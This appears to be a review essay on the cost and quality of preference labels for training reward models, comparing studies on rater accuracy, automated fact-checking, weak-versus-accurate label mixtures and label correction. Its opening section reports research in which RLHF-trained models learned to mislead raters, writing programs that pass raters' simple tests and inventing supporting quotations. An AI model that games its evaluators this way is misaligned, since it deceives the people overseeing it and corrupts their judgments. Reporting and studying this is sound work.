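Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters more time, better pay and a way to check. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

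The raters judged outputs from each model before and after RLHF. The training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it made the raters wrong more often:

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on chatbot users' votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
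| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Even before RLHF, raters got more than 40% of the passage questions wrong, not much better than guessing between two answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which few people can read in three minutes. The raters used all the time they had, and doubling the pay for a correct answer couldn't give them more.

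The programming result is more worrying for verification because these raters did check the programs, spending about nine minutes on each. When judging programs the model wrote after RLHF, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues had found in a pilot that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, and had rewarded the model for passing the two easiest benchmark tests. Incorrect programs typically failed a rater's first test before this training, but afterwards they could pass all three to five. The code had also become harder to read, so raters depended more on the tests.

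A label based on running a few simple tests counts as verified under the definition used here. But it systematically favours programs that handle simple inputs, and the model learned to exploit this bias. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models' mistakes fooled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on part of this study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the training code for the passage task and found that it cut each story to about 480 tokens, which left the model too little text to work out the answer in 86–88% of examples. The reward models didn't see the story at all. Training a model this way can reward it for sounding convincing but gives it little opportunity to earn reward by answering correctly.

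Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used the general reward model, with a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen in the original study. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model had also mattered. They didn't rerun the other two setups or repeat the human study, but they found that the code truncated about a third of the programming prompts.

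The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for how well people check outputs, because the raters had the passage regardless of what the model saw during training. It also doesn't undermine the raters' 40% error rate on outputs from before RLHF, or the finding that a few simple tests can miss a faulty program.

### What a check costs

Paying raters by the hour removes the incentive to rush. OpenAI did this for the comparisons in *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that searches the web and answers questions with references. Raters read both answers, judged how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported and then chose between the answers.

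Each comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the 21,548 that OpenAI collected took roughly 3,600 hours. Checking every comparison fully would have taken longer, because for most of the project raters had to complete every step only 10% of the time and could otherwise skip everything except the final choice. They agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other a preference. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about as often, but the two tasks are too different to conclude that the extra work achieved nothing.

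Raters did similar work for *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), checking whether citations supported a model's statements. They earned an average of $20 an hour through Surge AI, which also supplied about three-quarters of the WebGPT data. At that rate, a ten-minute comparison costs $3.33 in wages.

Even at this cost, OpenAI asked raters whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. It did not require independent research, which it thought would be difficult and subjective. DeepMind made a similar choice for GopherCite, a model that backs each answer with a quotation. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes a training set of 33,242 rated pairs, for which raters also judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

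The best GopherCite models gave supported and plausible answers to 80% of one set of factual questions, but they were no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A quotation can support a false claim if it comes from a document about a fictional world, for example, or from a web page that wrongly gives 1859 as the canal's opening date. When raters compared GopherCite's answers with human-written ones, their preferences often depended on the answers' structure rather than their content.

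Software can do some of the fact-checking. SAFE, a method from 2024, uses a language model to split a response into separate claims and search the web for evidence on each. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE cost $0.49 and took 28.7 minutes per response. SAFE's verdicts on individual claims matched the majority of three human checkers 84.5% of the time. The paper also introduces BAFE, which makes one search per claim instead of five. BAFE agreed with people more often, cost less than a seventh as much and ran about four times faster.

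The next table combines these figures. The times for Hosking and colleagues are upper limits calculated from the pay, and the cost for WebGPT assumes $20 an hour.

| Judgment | Time | Cost | Accuracy or agreement | Judgments per rater-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick quality scores for a pair (Hosking and colleagues) | up to 83 seconds | £0.30 | not comparable | 43 or more |
| Error checklist for a pair (Hosking and colleagues) | up to 166 seconds | £0.60 | missed most factual errors | about 22 or more |
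| Answer about a long passage (Wen and colleagues) | 3 minutes | $1.50–3 | 57–59% correct before RLHF | 20 |
| Program, with tests (Wen and colleagues) | 9 minutes | $1–9 | 69% correct before RLHF | 7 |
| Pair of answers with references (*WebGPT*) | 10 minutes | $3.33 | 73–74% agreement | 6 |
| Pair of responses checked by SAFE | 57 minutes of computing | $0.99 | 84.5% agreement per claim | no rater needed |
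| Pair of responses checked by BAFE | about 14 minutes of computing | under $0.14 | above 84.5% per claim | no rater needed |

At equal hourly pay, a WebGPT comparison costs at least seven times as much as a quick one. If errors are random and the slower labels are wrong 10% of the time, the break-even cost ratio justifies paying seven times as much only when the quick labels are wrong at least 35% of the time. That threshold rises to 37% if the slower labels are wrong 16% of the time, as 73% agreement would imply for independent errors. Wu's participants may have been wrong about that often, but most estimated error rates for other raters are lower.

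The calculation changes if quick raters share a bias that checking removes. With the bias of 0.1 used as an example in the theory section, the slower labels become the better choice once the budget reaches just 14 hours of rater time, enough for about 620 quick labels. The case for ten-minute checks therefore depends much more on whether they remove shared errors than on how many careless errors they prevent.

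Votes from chatbot users don't appear in the table because they take no paid time. Users also know better than anyone what they meant to ask. But as Cai and Li point out, a platform can't control what users ask or require them to judge the same pair twice, so it can't use the standard tests for careless raters. Asking experts to review each unique prompt and its responses would be impractical at the scale of a chatbot platform.

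### Whether tools remove the errors

Automated checks are cheap enough to use widely if they make labels more accurate. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave AI judges a fact-checker based on SAFE and two tools that run code, one for programming and one for maths. The judge selects the tools that suit the responses, runs them, and uses the results to choose a response. If no tool seems useful, it makes an ordinary judgment.

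To know which response was right, the researchers built their own test pairs. For long factual answers, they inserted errors into one of two responses. For programming, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with solutions by GPT-4 that failed. The judges picked the correct response this often:

| Task and judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
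| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming, GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming, judge with a detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

The programming judges without tools did worse than chance. They preferred GPT-4's broken code to working code, possibly because language models tend to favour text like their own. Running the code removed much of this shared error, but judges with tools still got more than a quarter of their verdicts wrong. The test exaggerates the problem because GPT-4 wrote all of the incorrect solutions and none of the correct ones. A preference for its style therefore always counted as a mistake.

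For factual answers, the detailed prompt, which asks the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, raised accuracy by 15 points, and adding search raised it by only 2 more. If the remaining errors are random, a judgment made with tools is worth 5.7 times the price of one made with the simple prompt, but only 1.15 times the price of one made with the detailed prompt. Developers will overestimate the value of an expensive check if they compare it with badly designed cheap labels.

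Three non-expert human raters labelled the same factual pairs. They declared a tie 18% of the time and were right in 76.8% of the remaining cases, so breaking their ties at random would make them right about 72% of the time overall. This is the closest thing to a later test of Hosking and colleagues' finding. The raters did better than the 2023 crowdworkers, but their task was easier because they only had to choose the worse of two responses, not find every error in each.

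Tools helped less on other tasks. On hard maths problems, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and judges given only the detailed prompt did better, although judges with tools did better on another maths benchmark. Checking can make labels worse when quick judgments are nearly always right. On easy programming problems, judges that were more than 97% accurate without tools lost up to 9 percentage points of accuracy when they used them.

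Findeis and colleagues read 30 cases in which the judge with tools chose wrongly. In 9, it used the wrong tool, for instance checking facts when the better response was the one that refused an unsafe request. In 18, it made the same mistake without tools. The judge also had to assess whether the information it found on the web was reliable, and nothing in the system checked that assessment.

Giving people an AI assistant has produced weaker results. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters saw written criticisms of the answers they were comparing. The criticisms made raters faster. Criticisms written by people also made raters more accurate, but the accuracy gain from model-written ones was too small to distinguish from noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment because it needed so much labelling. The model is now very old, so a current one might help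 more. The test was also a poor way to detect help with hidden errors, because it treated the combined opinion of five unassisted people as the truth. A rater who acted on a criticism that exposed a mistake all five had missed would have been marked wrong.

Raters who worked faster without clearly becoming more accurate may have been relying on the assistant, or the criticisms may have saved them some reading. More direct evidence of over-reliance comes from a 2023 study, cited by Hosking and colleagues, in which people relied too much on a language model's explanations when these were convincing but wrong. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of statistics. The rater agreed and gave the statistics as a reason. The passage was on the same screen, and searching it for any one of the invented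 figures would have exposed the fabrication.

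## Experiments that trade label quality against quantity

In theory, the size of the budget affects whether cheap labels are the better buy only if the cheap labels share a systematic error. Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this most directly in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, though they used questions with right answers instead of preference pairs. They set the price of accurate labels at ten times that of weak, error-prone ones, then trained a model on different mixtures that each budget could buy.

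### How the best mixture changes with the budget

In each task, a model decides whether a proposed answer is correct. The accurate labels came from benchmarks on science, reading comprehension and common sense. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model that Mallen and Belrose had trained on 8,000 correctly labeled examples. They then trained Llama-3 8B on the weak labels first and the accurate ones second. An accurate label cost 1 unit and a weak one cost 0.1.

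These are the best results on three of the tasks. The last column follows from the prices.

| Budget in units | Best accuracy | Weak labels, share of all labels | Weak labels, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

On average across five tasks, weak labels alone worked best for budgets up to 64 units, a mixture for budgets of 256 to 512, and accurate labels alone from 1,024. The table still includes some weak labels at 1,025 units, but they use very little of the budget.

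Mallen and Belrose attribute the pattern to diminishing returns. Weak labels are right more often than not, so the first few hundred improve the model. After that, each additional weak label helps little, and the money is better spent on accurate ones. Once the budget covers enough accurate labels to train the model almost fully, adding weak labels doesn't help.

Random errors alone would not produce this switch. If 30% of the weak labels are wrong at random, ten of them carry as much information as 1.6 accurate ones, so at a tenth of the price they should give better results at every budget. The switch suggests that the small model's mistakes follow a pattern the larger model can learn, which is consistent with a bias floor. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that memorises random mistakes would also do worse than the rule predicts.

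The price of weak labels mattered less than one might expect. Even at a hundredth of the price of accurate labels, the best mixture at 4,097 units included none of them in at least one variant of the training method. At half the price, they were poor value, and the best accuracy at 257 units fell from 77% to 63%. Weak labels from a model eight times as large were better and did well alone, which made mixtures less useful.

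Putting two solved examples in the prompt during training raised accuracy at a budget of 65 units from 70% to 75%, with no additional labels. That is close to the 77% reached with 257 units and no examples in the prompt. Whether the two examples had weak or accurate labels made little difference.

### Why larger models switch earlier

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, with three models. The weak labels, from an older OpenAI model, were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's ability to answer the questions, while 256 were enough to bring out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so they found no budget at which weak labels were necessary for that model.

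Their explanation is that a model learns many of the answers during pretraining, and the labels mainly show it which question to answer. A larger model needs fewer examples for this, so a smaller budget covers all the accurate labels it needs. They call the evidence weak because it comes from a single benchmark and OpenAI's service may train models differently from their own code.

If the explanation is right, it applies to only some of what a reward model learns. A language model that can already date the opening of the Suez Canal to 1869 may need only a few verified labels to learn that raters reward the correct date, but it has no prior information about how long a particular company's users like answers to be.

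The experiment also differs from preference labelling in why mistakes occur, since a small model errs because it doesn't know the answer, while a hurried person may err because a response sounds confident. The prices are invented and leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak labeler. The budgets at which the best mixture changed therefore don't show what a developer should spend, although the order of the changes may well be the same for preference labels.

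### Error rate and dataset size in reward models

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, varied both label quality and quantity for actual preference pairs. An existing reward model labeled the pairs, and a setting $\beta$ controlled its reliability. Like Gao and colleagues' simulated rater, it made most of its mistakes on close pairs. With the number of labels fixed at 40,000, lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 0.5 raised the error rate from 5% to 38%. In separate runs, they fixed $\beta$ at 1 and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. They judged each new reward model by how much best-of-500 selection with it improved the true score.

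Both accuracy and quantity helped, but the two sets of runs do not compare them evenly. By the rule for random errors, cutting the error rate from 38% to 5% makes each label 14 times as informative, whereas the number of labels rose only eightfold. Sun and colleagues did not price the labels or calculate how many extra ones would offset a given error rate.

Their clearer result concerns the loss. The alternative they tested ignores the pairing. It treats every preferred response as a "good" example and every rejected one as a "bad" example, trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, and uses the classifier's output as the score:

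$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)\big) - \log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y_l))\big)$$

Bradley-Terry training did better than the classifier when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifier's performance declined less as errors increased, and with $\beta$ at 1 it did better than Bradley-Terry training at every dataset size.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, while Bradley-Terry training also fits the probability of each preference, which is harder. They did not test whether this explains the classifier's advantage. The simulated rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula at every level of reliability, so the advantage can't be due to a false Bradley-Terry assumption. It must come from how the two losses perform with a limited amount of noisy data. The classifier's weakness with accurate labels is easier to explain, since it counts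 a good response as bad whenever it lost to an excellent one.

A developer who has only noisy labels could therefore improve the reward model somewhat by changing the loss, without paying for more labels. This would not correct a bias shared across the labels, because the model would learn it under either loss.

Sun and colleagues also point out that a rater's accuracy depends on the pair being compared as well as on the rater. In their example, response quality follows a bell curve and a rater labels 67% of pairs correctly. Accuracy rises to 84% if either the rater's reliability or the spread in response quality roughly triples. Choosing responses that differ more in quality can therefore replace some of the spending on better raters.

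The choice of pairs mattered a great deal in these tests. Reward models trained on the two middle-ranked responses out of ten often failed to improve outputs at all, and randomly drawn pairs were nearly as close in quality. Comparing responses to different prompts widened the gaps and gave better reward models. But the simulated rater could compare any two scores, while a person may not know whether an answer about the Suez Canal is better than a poem.

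### More candidates per comparison

Another way to put more effort into each label is to show the rater more responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies datasets in which someone picks the best of $N$ candidates and pairs it with one of the others. With $N = 2$, this is an ordinary comparison.

They analyse a simplified version in which the rejected response is an independent random draw. Let $F(y)$ be the share of candidates that are no better than $y$. The margin the reward model learns between a better response $y$ and a worse one $y'$ is then, apart from a term that stays bounded as $N$ grows,

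$$N \log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median, each additional candidate adds about 0.59 to the margin. Wider margins help when labels are scarce, because the model can rank the two responses correctly even if its score estimates are quite poor. But as $N$ grows, the winners all come from the top of the range, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful.

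In a simulation with 131,072 labels, $N = 2$ beat $N = 8$ by up to 10 percentage points. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, large $N$ did better when labels were few, and small $N$ at best matched it when labels were plentiful. On these prompts, 2,048 labels with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels with $N = 2$.

Because choosing the best of 16 was worth four ordinary comparisons, it pays only if it costs less than four times as much as one, leaving aside the cost of generating the responses. Finding the winner through a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, since each one eliminates a single candidate, and a developer who paid for all 15 could train on all of them. Pukdee and colleagues say that such a tournament needs at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons for $N$ candidates, which would be 4 here, but that is the number of rounds. Even a rater who picks the winner in one pass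 has to read eight times as much text as for an ordinary comparison. The extra effort makes more sense for images, which people can compare at a glance.

This study used another reward model as the judge, and all the labels were correct, so it doesn't show what happens when raters miss errors. If raters share a bias, comparing more responses at once (a larger $N$) could make its effect worse. A hurried rater who likes polish will choose the most polished response, which is likely to fall further short of the best one when there are 16 responses than when there are two.

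### Splitting a budget between truths and preferences

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for dividing a budget between two kinds of label in a somewhat different problem. Two AI models each predict a number, such as how polite a message is. A person can either say which prediction is closer to the truth, for 1 unit of the budget, or supply the true value, for $\rho$ units. The goal is to estimate some statistic of the true values as precisely as possible.

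Let $e_3$ be how much of the relevant variation the free AI guesses explain, $e_2$ how much the guesses and a preference explain together, and $e_1$ how much the true value explains. Some of the budget should go to preferences if

$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}$$

Suppose the guesses explain 40% of the variation, a preference raises that to 50%, and the true value explains all of it. The true value then adds 60 percentage points and a preference adds 10, so preferences are worth buying if a true value costs more than six times as much as a preference. Like the break-even cost ratio, this rule compares relative price with relative information.

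Preferences can't entirely replace true values, however cheap they are, because knowing which of two guesses is closer to the true value doesn't reveal whether both are far too high. Dong and colleagues prove that if the true value contains any information that a preference doesn't, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero.

They tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, with guesses from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. They priced a true score at 20 to 200 times as much as a preference. Splitting the budget between true scores and preferences gave narrower confidence intervals than spending it all on true scores, with about the same reliability. However, the preferences were calculated from the true scores, so none were wrong. The budget also left out the 1,000 true scores used to work out the split,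 which would have been a large expense at those prices.

### Human and synthetic pairs for the same money

One recent experiment uses realistic prices and preference data. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human-labelled pairs, at an estimated $1.30 each, with synthetic pairs at 1 to 2 cents each. For the synthetic pairs, one AI model wrote the conversations and another chose between the responses. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic pairs on helpfulness.

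They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO. Synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where they tested both. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars spent, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. With human data, the win rate on helpfulness rose more slowly and passed the best synthetic result only at $13,000, for two of the three models, and on summarisation it never did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best win rates were 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

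The early plateau is consistent with a bias floor, and Banerjee and colleagues also attribute it to the quality of the synthetic data, which all came from one small generator and one judge. Part of the later decline came from responses that broke off mid-sentence. When one model's helpfulness win rate fell from 88% to 79%, the share of its responses that were cut off this way rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

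The comparison can't isolate the value of the labels, because the two kinds of data also contain different prompts and responses. A model that imitates better-written responses will improve even if the preference labels are no more accurate. An AI judge also determined the win rates, and it may favour the same kinds of responses as the AI that labelled the synthetic pairs. On 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

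Combining human and synthetic labels didn't help Banerjee and colleagues, which seems to contradict the mixtures that worked for Mallen and Belrose. With a budget of $13,000, 95–99% of it spent on human data, the average result never beat the better source used alone. The order of training may explain some of the difference. Mallen and Belrose trained Llama-3 8B on the accurate labels last, so those labels could correct what it had learned from the weak ones, whereas Banerjee and colleagues combined both kinds in a single run. Their human labels also came from ordinary annotation projects, and nobody had established that they contained fewer errors than the synthetic ones.

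The $1.30 figure is based on the cost of a different Anthropic dataset, but any price from $1.00 to $1.60 gave the same overall result. The synthetic pairs could have cost even less. More than 98% of the money for the helpfulness pairs was spent on querying the AI judge 32 times per pair to get a majority vote, even though, on average, 92% of its votes agreed with the majority.

### Checked and unchecked human labels at equal cost

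No published experiment seems to have compared reward models trained on checked and unchecked human preference pairs bought with the same budget. *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closest: it compares stricter and looser labelling protocols, but apparently doesn't match them on cost. Its annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at $0.10 to $0.70, so the protocols could differ greatly in price. $7,000 would buy 70,000 pairs at the lowest price but only 10,000 at the highest.

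A fair test would give the same raters the same kinds of prompts and change only whether they had to verify their labels. It would need several budgets, because the result could depend on the budget. In the experiment by Mallen and Belrose, a developer who tested only at a budget of 65 units would have bought only weak labels, while one who tested only at 4,097 would have bought no weak labels. Other people would have to verify the test pairs, including some in which the more polished response is wrong. Otherwise, a reward model trained on quick labels could score well by reproducing the raters' bias.

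The cost is modest for an AI company. At an estimated $3.33 per WebGPT comparison, 10,000 checked pairs would cost about $33,000, and the quick labels would cost about another $33,000.

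## Experiments that verify only a chosen part of the data

A developer can also buy cheap labels for the whole dataset, verify a small part of it, and use that part to correct the rest. One way is to measure how far off the cheap labels are on average and adjust the training, without identifying which labels are wrong. Another is to look for the wrong labels and fix them one at a time.

### Subtracting the average error

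Suppose cheap labels on 50,000 pairs favour the more polished response 61% of the time. A developer verifies a random 500 of those pairs. The cheap labels favour the more polished response in 60% of this sample, and the verified labels in only 51%. The cheap labels therefore overstate the preference by about 9 points, and subtracting this from 61% gives an estimate of 52% for the whole dataset. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It corrects for bias in the cheap labels whatever mistakes they contain, and if the two kinds of label usually agree, its estimate is more precise than one from the 500 verified labels alone.

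Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the idea to every step of training. They compute three average gradients: $g_v$ from $n$ verified labels, $g_c$ from cheap labels on the same $n$ pairs, and $G_c$ from cheap labels on $N$ other pairs. The model then learns from a mixture:

$$\hat g = a\,g_v + b\,G_c + (1-a-b)\,g_c$$

Setting $a=1$ and $b=0$ uses only the verified labels, and $a=0$ and $b=1$ only the cheap ones. With $a=b=1$, the mixture is $G_c + (g_v - g_c)$, the same subtraction as in the polish example. If $B$ is the size of the gap between the average cheap gradient and the average verified one, the mixture has a bias of $(1-a)B$. Its expected squared error is

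$$(1-a)^2B^2 + \frac{a^2\sigma^2 + (1-a-b)^2\sigma_c^2 + 2a(1-a-b)\,C}{n} + \frac{b^2\sigma_c^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the variances of the verified and cheap gradients from pair to pair, and $C$ is their covariance. With unlimited cheap labels the last term vanishes, and the best choice of $a$ and $b$ leaves an error of

$$\frac{B^2 S}{nB^2 + S}, \qquad S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_c^2}$$

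$S$ is the part of the verified labels' variance that the cheap labels can't predict.

With $S=1$, $B^2=0.01$ and $n=100$, as in the bias-floor example, the best mixture has $a = 0.5$ and an error of 0.005. In that example, cheap labels alone and verified labels alone each left an error of 0.01. Here, verified labels alone leave an error above 0.01 if the cheap labels help to predict them, because $\sigma^2$ is then larger than $S$.

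That is the most favourable case. The reciprocal of the best error is $1/B^2 + n/S$, so the mixture can at most halve the smaller of $B^2$ and $S/n$, and only when they are equal. With 10 verified labels the error is 0.0091 instead of 0.01, and with 1,000 it is 0.00091 instead of 0.001.

An unbiased method can't get below $S/n$. It has to set $a=1$, which gives the verified gradient its full weight and all of its sampling noise. The cheap labels can cancel the noise they share with the verified labels, but only the $n$ verified pairs contain information about the rest. If the two gradients have a correlation of 0.8, $S$ is 36% of $\sigma^2$, and each verified label is as useful as 2.8 would be without the cheap labels. Adding more cheap labels would not raise that figure. ABC-Align gets below the limit by reducing $a$ and accepting some bias. Because $B$ and $S$ aren't known in advance, it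 uses the verified pairs to adjust $a$ and $b$ during training.

### How well the correction works

For their main reward-model test, Frankel and colleagues used about 80,000 preference pairs assembled by Skywork. They kept the original labels on 1–10% of the pairs as the trusted set and flipped 5–20% of the other labels at random to imitate a cheap labeller. In the hardest setting, with 1% of the labels trusted and 20% of the rest flipped, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the trusted labels alone.

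These errors are random, so by the exchange rate for such errors, 77,000 labels with 20% flips are worth about 28,000 correct ones. Pooling all the labels should therefore have worked very well, but it did worse than the unbiased correction. Every method had the same number of training updates, which may have been too few to use all the data. In another test, with five times as many trusted labels and half the flip rate, ABC-Align reached only about 68%, which is hard to reconcile with the 77%.

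A second experiment replaced the flips with labels from small reward models, whose disagreements with the original labels were concentrated on features such as verbosity and formatting. With 5% trusted labels, the accuracies were:

| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
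| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels did more harm than good once agreement fell to 66%, while both corrections still helped. The untrained scorer in the last row agrees with the trusted labels half the time, so it should add nothing, and in theory ABC-Align should do no better than an unbiased method. But it did 5 points better, about the same lead as with the real reward models. Some of its advantage must come from something other than the cheap labels. Perhaps the mixing limits overfitting to the small trusted set.

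With DPO, ABC-Align ranked 72% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly when 5% of the labels were trusted, compared with 69% for the unbiased correction, 67% for pooling and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. Training on the trusted labels alone reached only 68% even when 30% of the labels were trusted. The paper calls the trusted labels human, but UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, and the cheap labels were those same labels with 10% flipped at random.

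The test closest to real verification used school maths problems. The trusted reward came from checking the final answer, and a reward model scored the remaining problems. With trusted rewards on 5% of problems, the trained model solved 72.1% of new problems, 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than with the unbiased correction.

### RLTHF: asking people about likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, try to find the wrong labels. Their method works in rounds:

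1. GPT-4o labels every pair, guided by a short description of the task.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. Its margin on a pair is negative if it prefers the response GPT-4o rejected.
3. Pairs with large positive margins keep their labels. Where the margin is most negative, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
4. People label some of the remaining pairs, starting at the low end, where the reward model's scores give GPT-4o's choice the least support.
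5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the pairs whose AI labels look safest. The next round starts from its scores.

They ran these rounds on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to relabel the full dataset. On HH-RLHF, the rounds raised reward-model accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. On TL;DR, the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen HH-RLHF pairs produced about a sixteenth of the gain. Random checks could hardly have helped much, because if a quarter of GPT-4o's labels are wrong, labeling a random 6% of the dataset corrects only 1.5% of it.

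The claim of full human quality is based on tests of language models trained on the relabelled data. On HH-RLHF, the RLTHF model won 58.1% of comparisons with its starting model. A model trained on human labels for every pair won 55.7%, and one trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2%.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues collected no new human labels for this experiment. When the method selected a pair for human labelling, they used the label from the existing dataset, which they had already altered. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that didn't match its prediction, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the altered labels as the truth in all their experiments. They argue that the original errors would have unfairly penalised a method that selects hard pairs for human labelling. In support, they report that training on the altered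 HH-RLHF labels gave a win rate of 55.7%, against 51.0% for the originals, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

That choice makes the 6–7% figure look better than the result a developer should expect. The labels treated as correct in these tests are the ones a reward model could learn to predict, which favors a method built around a reward model. Wu's reward model reached only about 67% accuracy on the original HH-RLHF labels. The model that cleaned the labels had also learned from the whole dataset of 161,000 human labels, so each of the 9,700 answers drew on information that a developer starting from scratch wouldn't have. The cleaning would also keep any mistake that most raters shared.

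### Which pairs to check

RLTHF's label cleaning comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. The paper defines a pair's preference strength as the average margin of the ten models. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. Among held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. A reward model trained only on the tenth of the data with the lowest preference strength did worse than chance, and reversing those labels improved it.

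If GPT-4 is right, checking labels helps least at the extremes. Reversing all the lowest-scoring labels would leave 16% wrong, and keeping all the highest-scoring ones would leave 4% wrong. Near zero, neither reversing nor keeping the labels would get much more than half of them right, so checking there would correct the most labels. But some of those labels hardly matter. In one near-zero pair, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both responses ask what kind the user wants.

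Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested whether close pairs are worth labelling. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which gives 28 possible pairs, and used the model's own implied rewards to predict each pair's margin, the difference in reward between its two responses. Labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted margins produced better models than labelling random pairs, and labelling those with the largest produced the worst. Over three rounds of training, the model kept improving when they chose small-margin pairs but stalled when they chose pairs at random.

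Yang and colleagues selected pairs by the predicted gap in quality, not the true one, so their result may not contradict that of Sun and colleagues, whose reward models learned more from responses that differed widely in quality. A small predicted margin may mean that two responses are equally good, or that the model hasn't yet learned to tell them apart, and a label is useful in the second case. The model ranked the small-margin pairs correctly only about 55% of the time.

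Another reward model supplied the labels for this experiment, so hard pairs took no more effort to label than easy ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored differences in difficulty. Human raters take longer on close pairs and make more errors, which could cancel much of the benefit.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) combines automatic acceptance, automatic reversal and checking in a robotics method called ROVED. A small vision-language model labels which of two clips of a robot better matches a description of the task. ROVED accepts the label if the reward model gives it a high enough probability, reverses it if that probability is below 1 in 1,000, and otherwise may send the clips to an oracle, a trusted source of labels. ROVED also uses the oracle's labels to improve the vision-language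 model.

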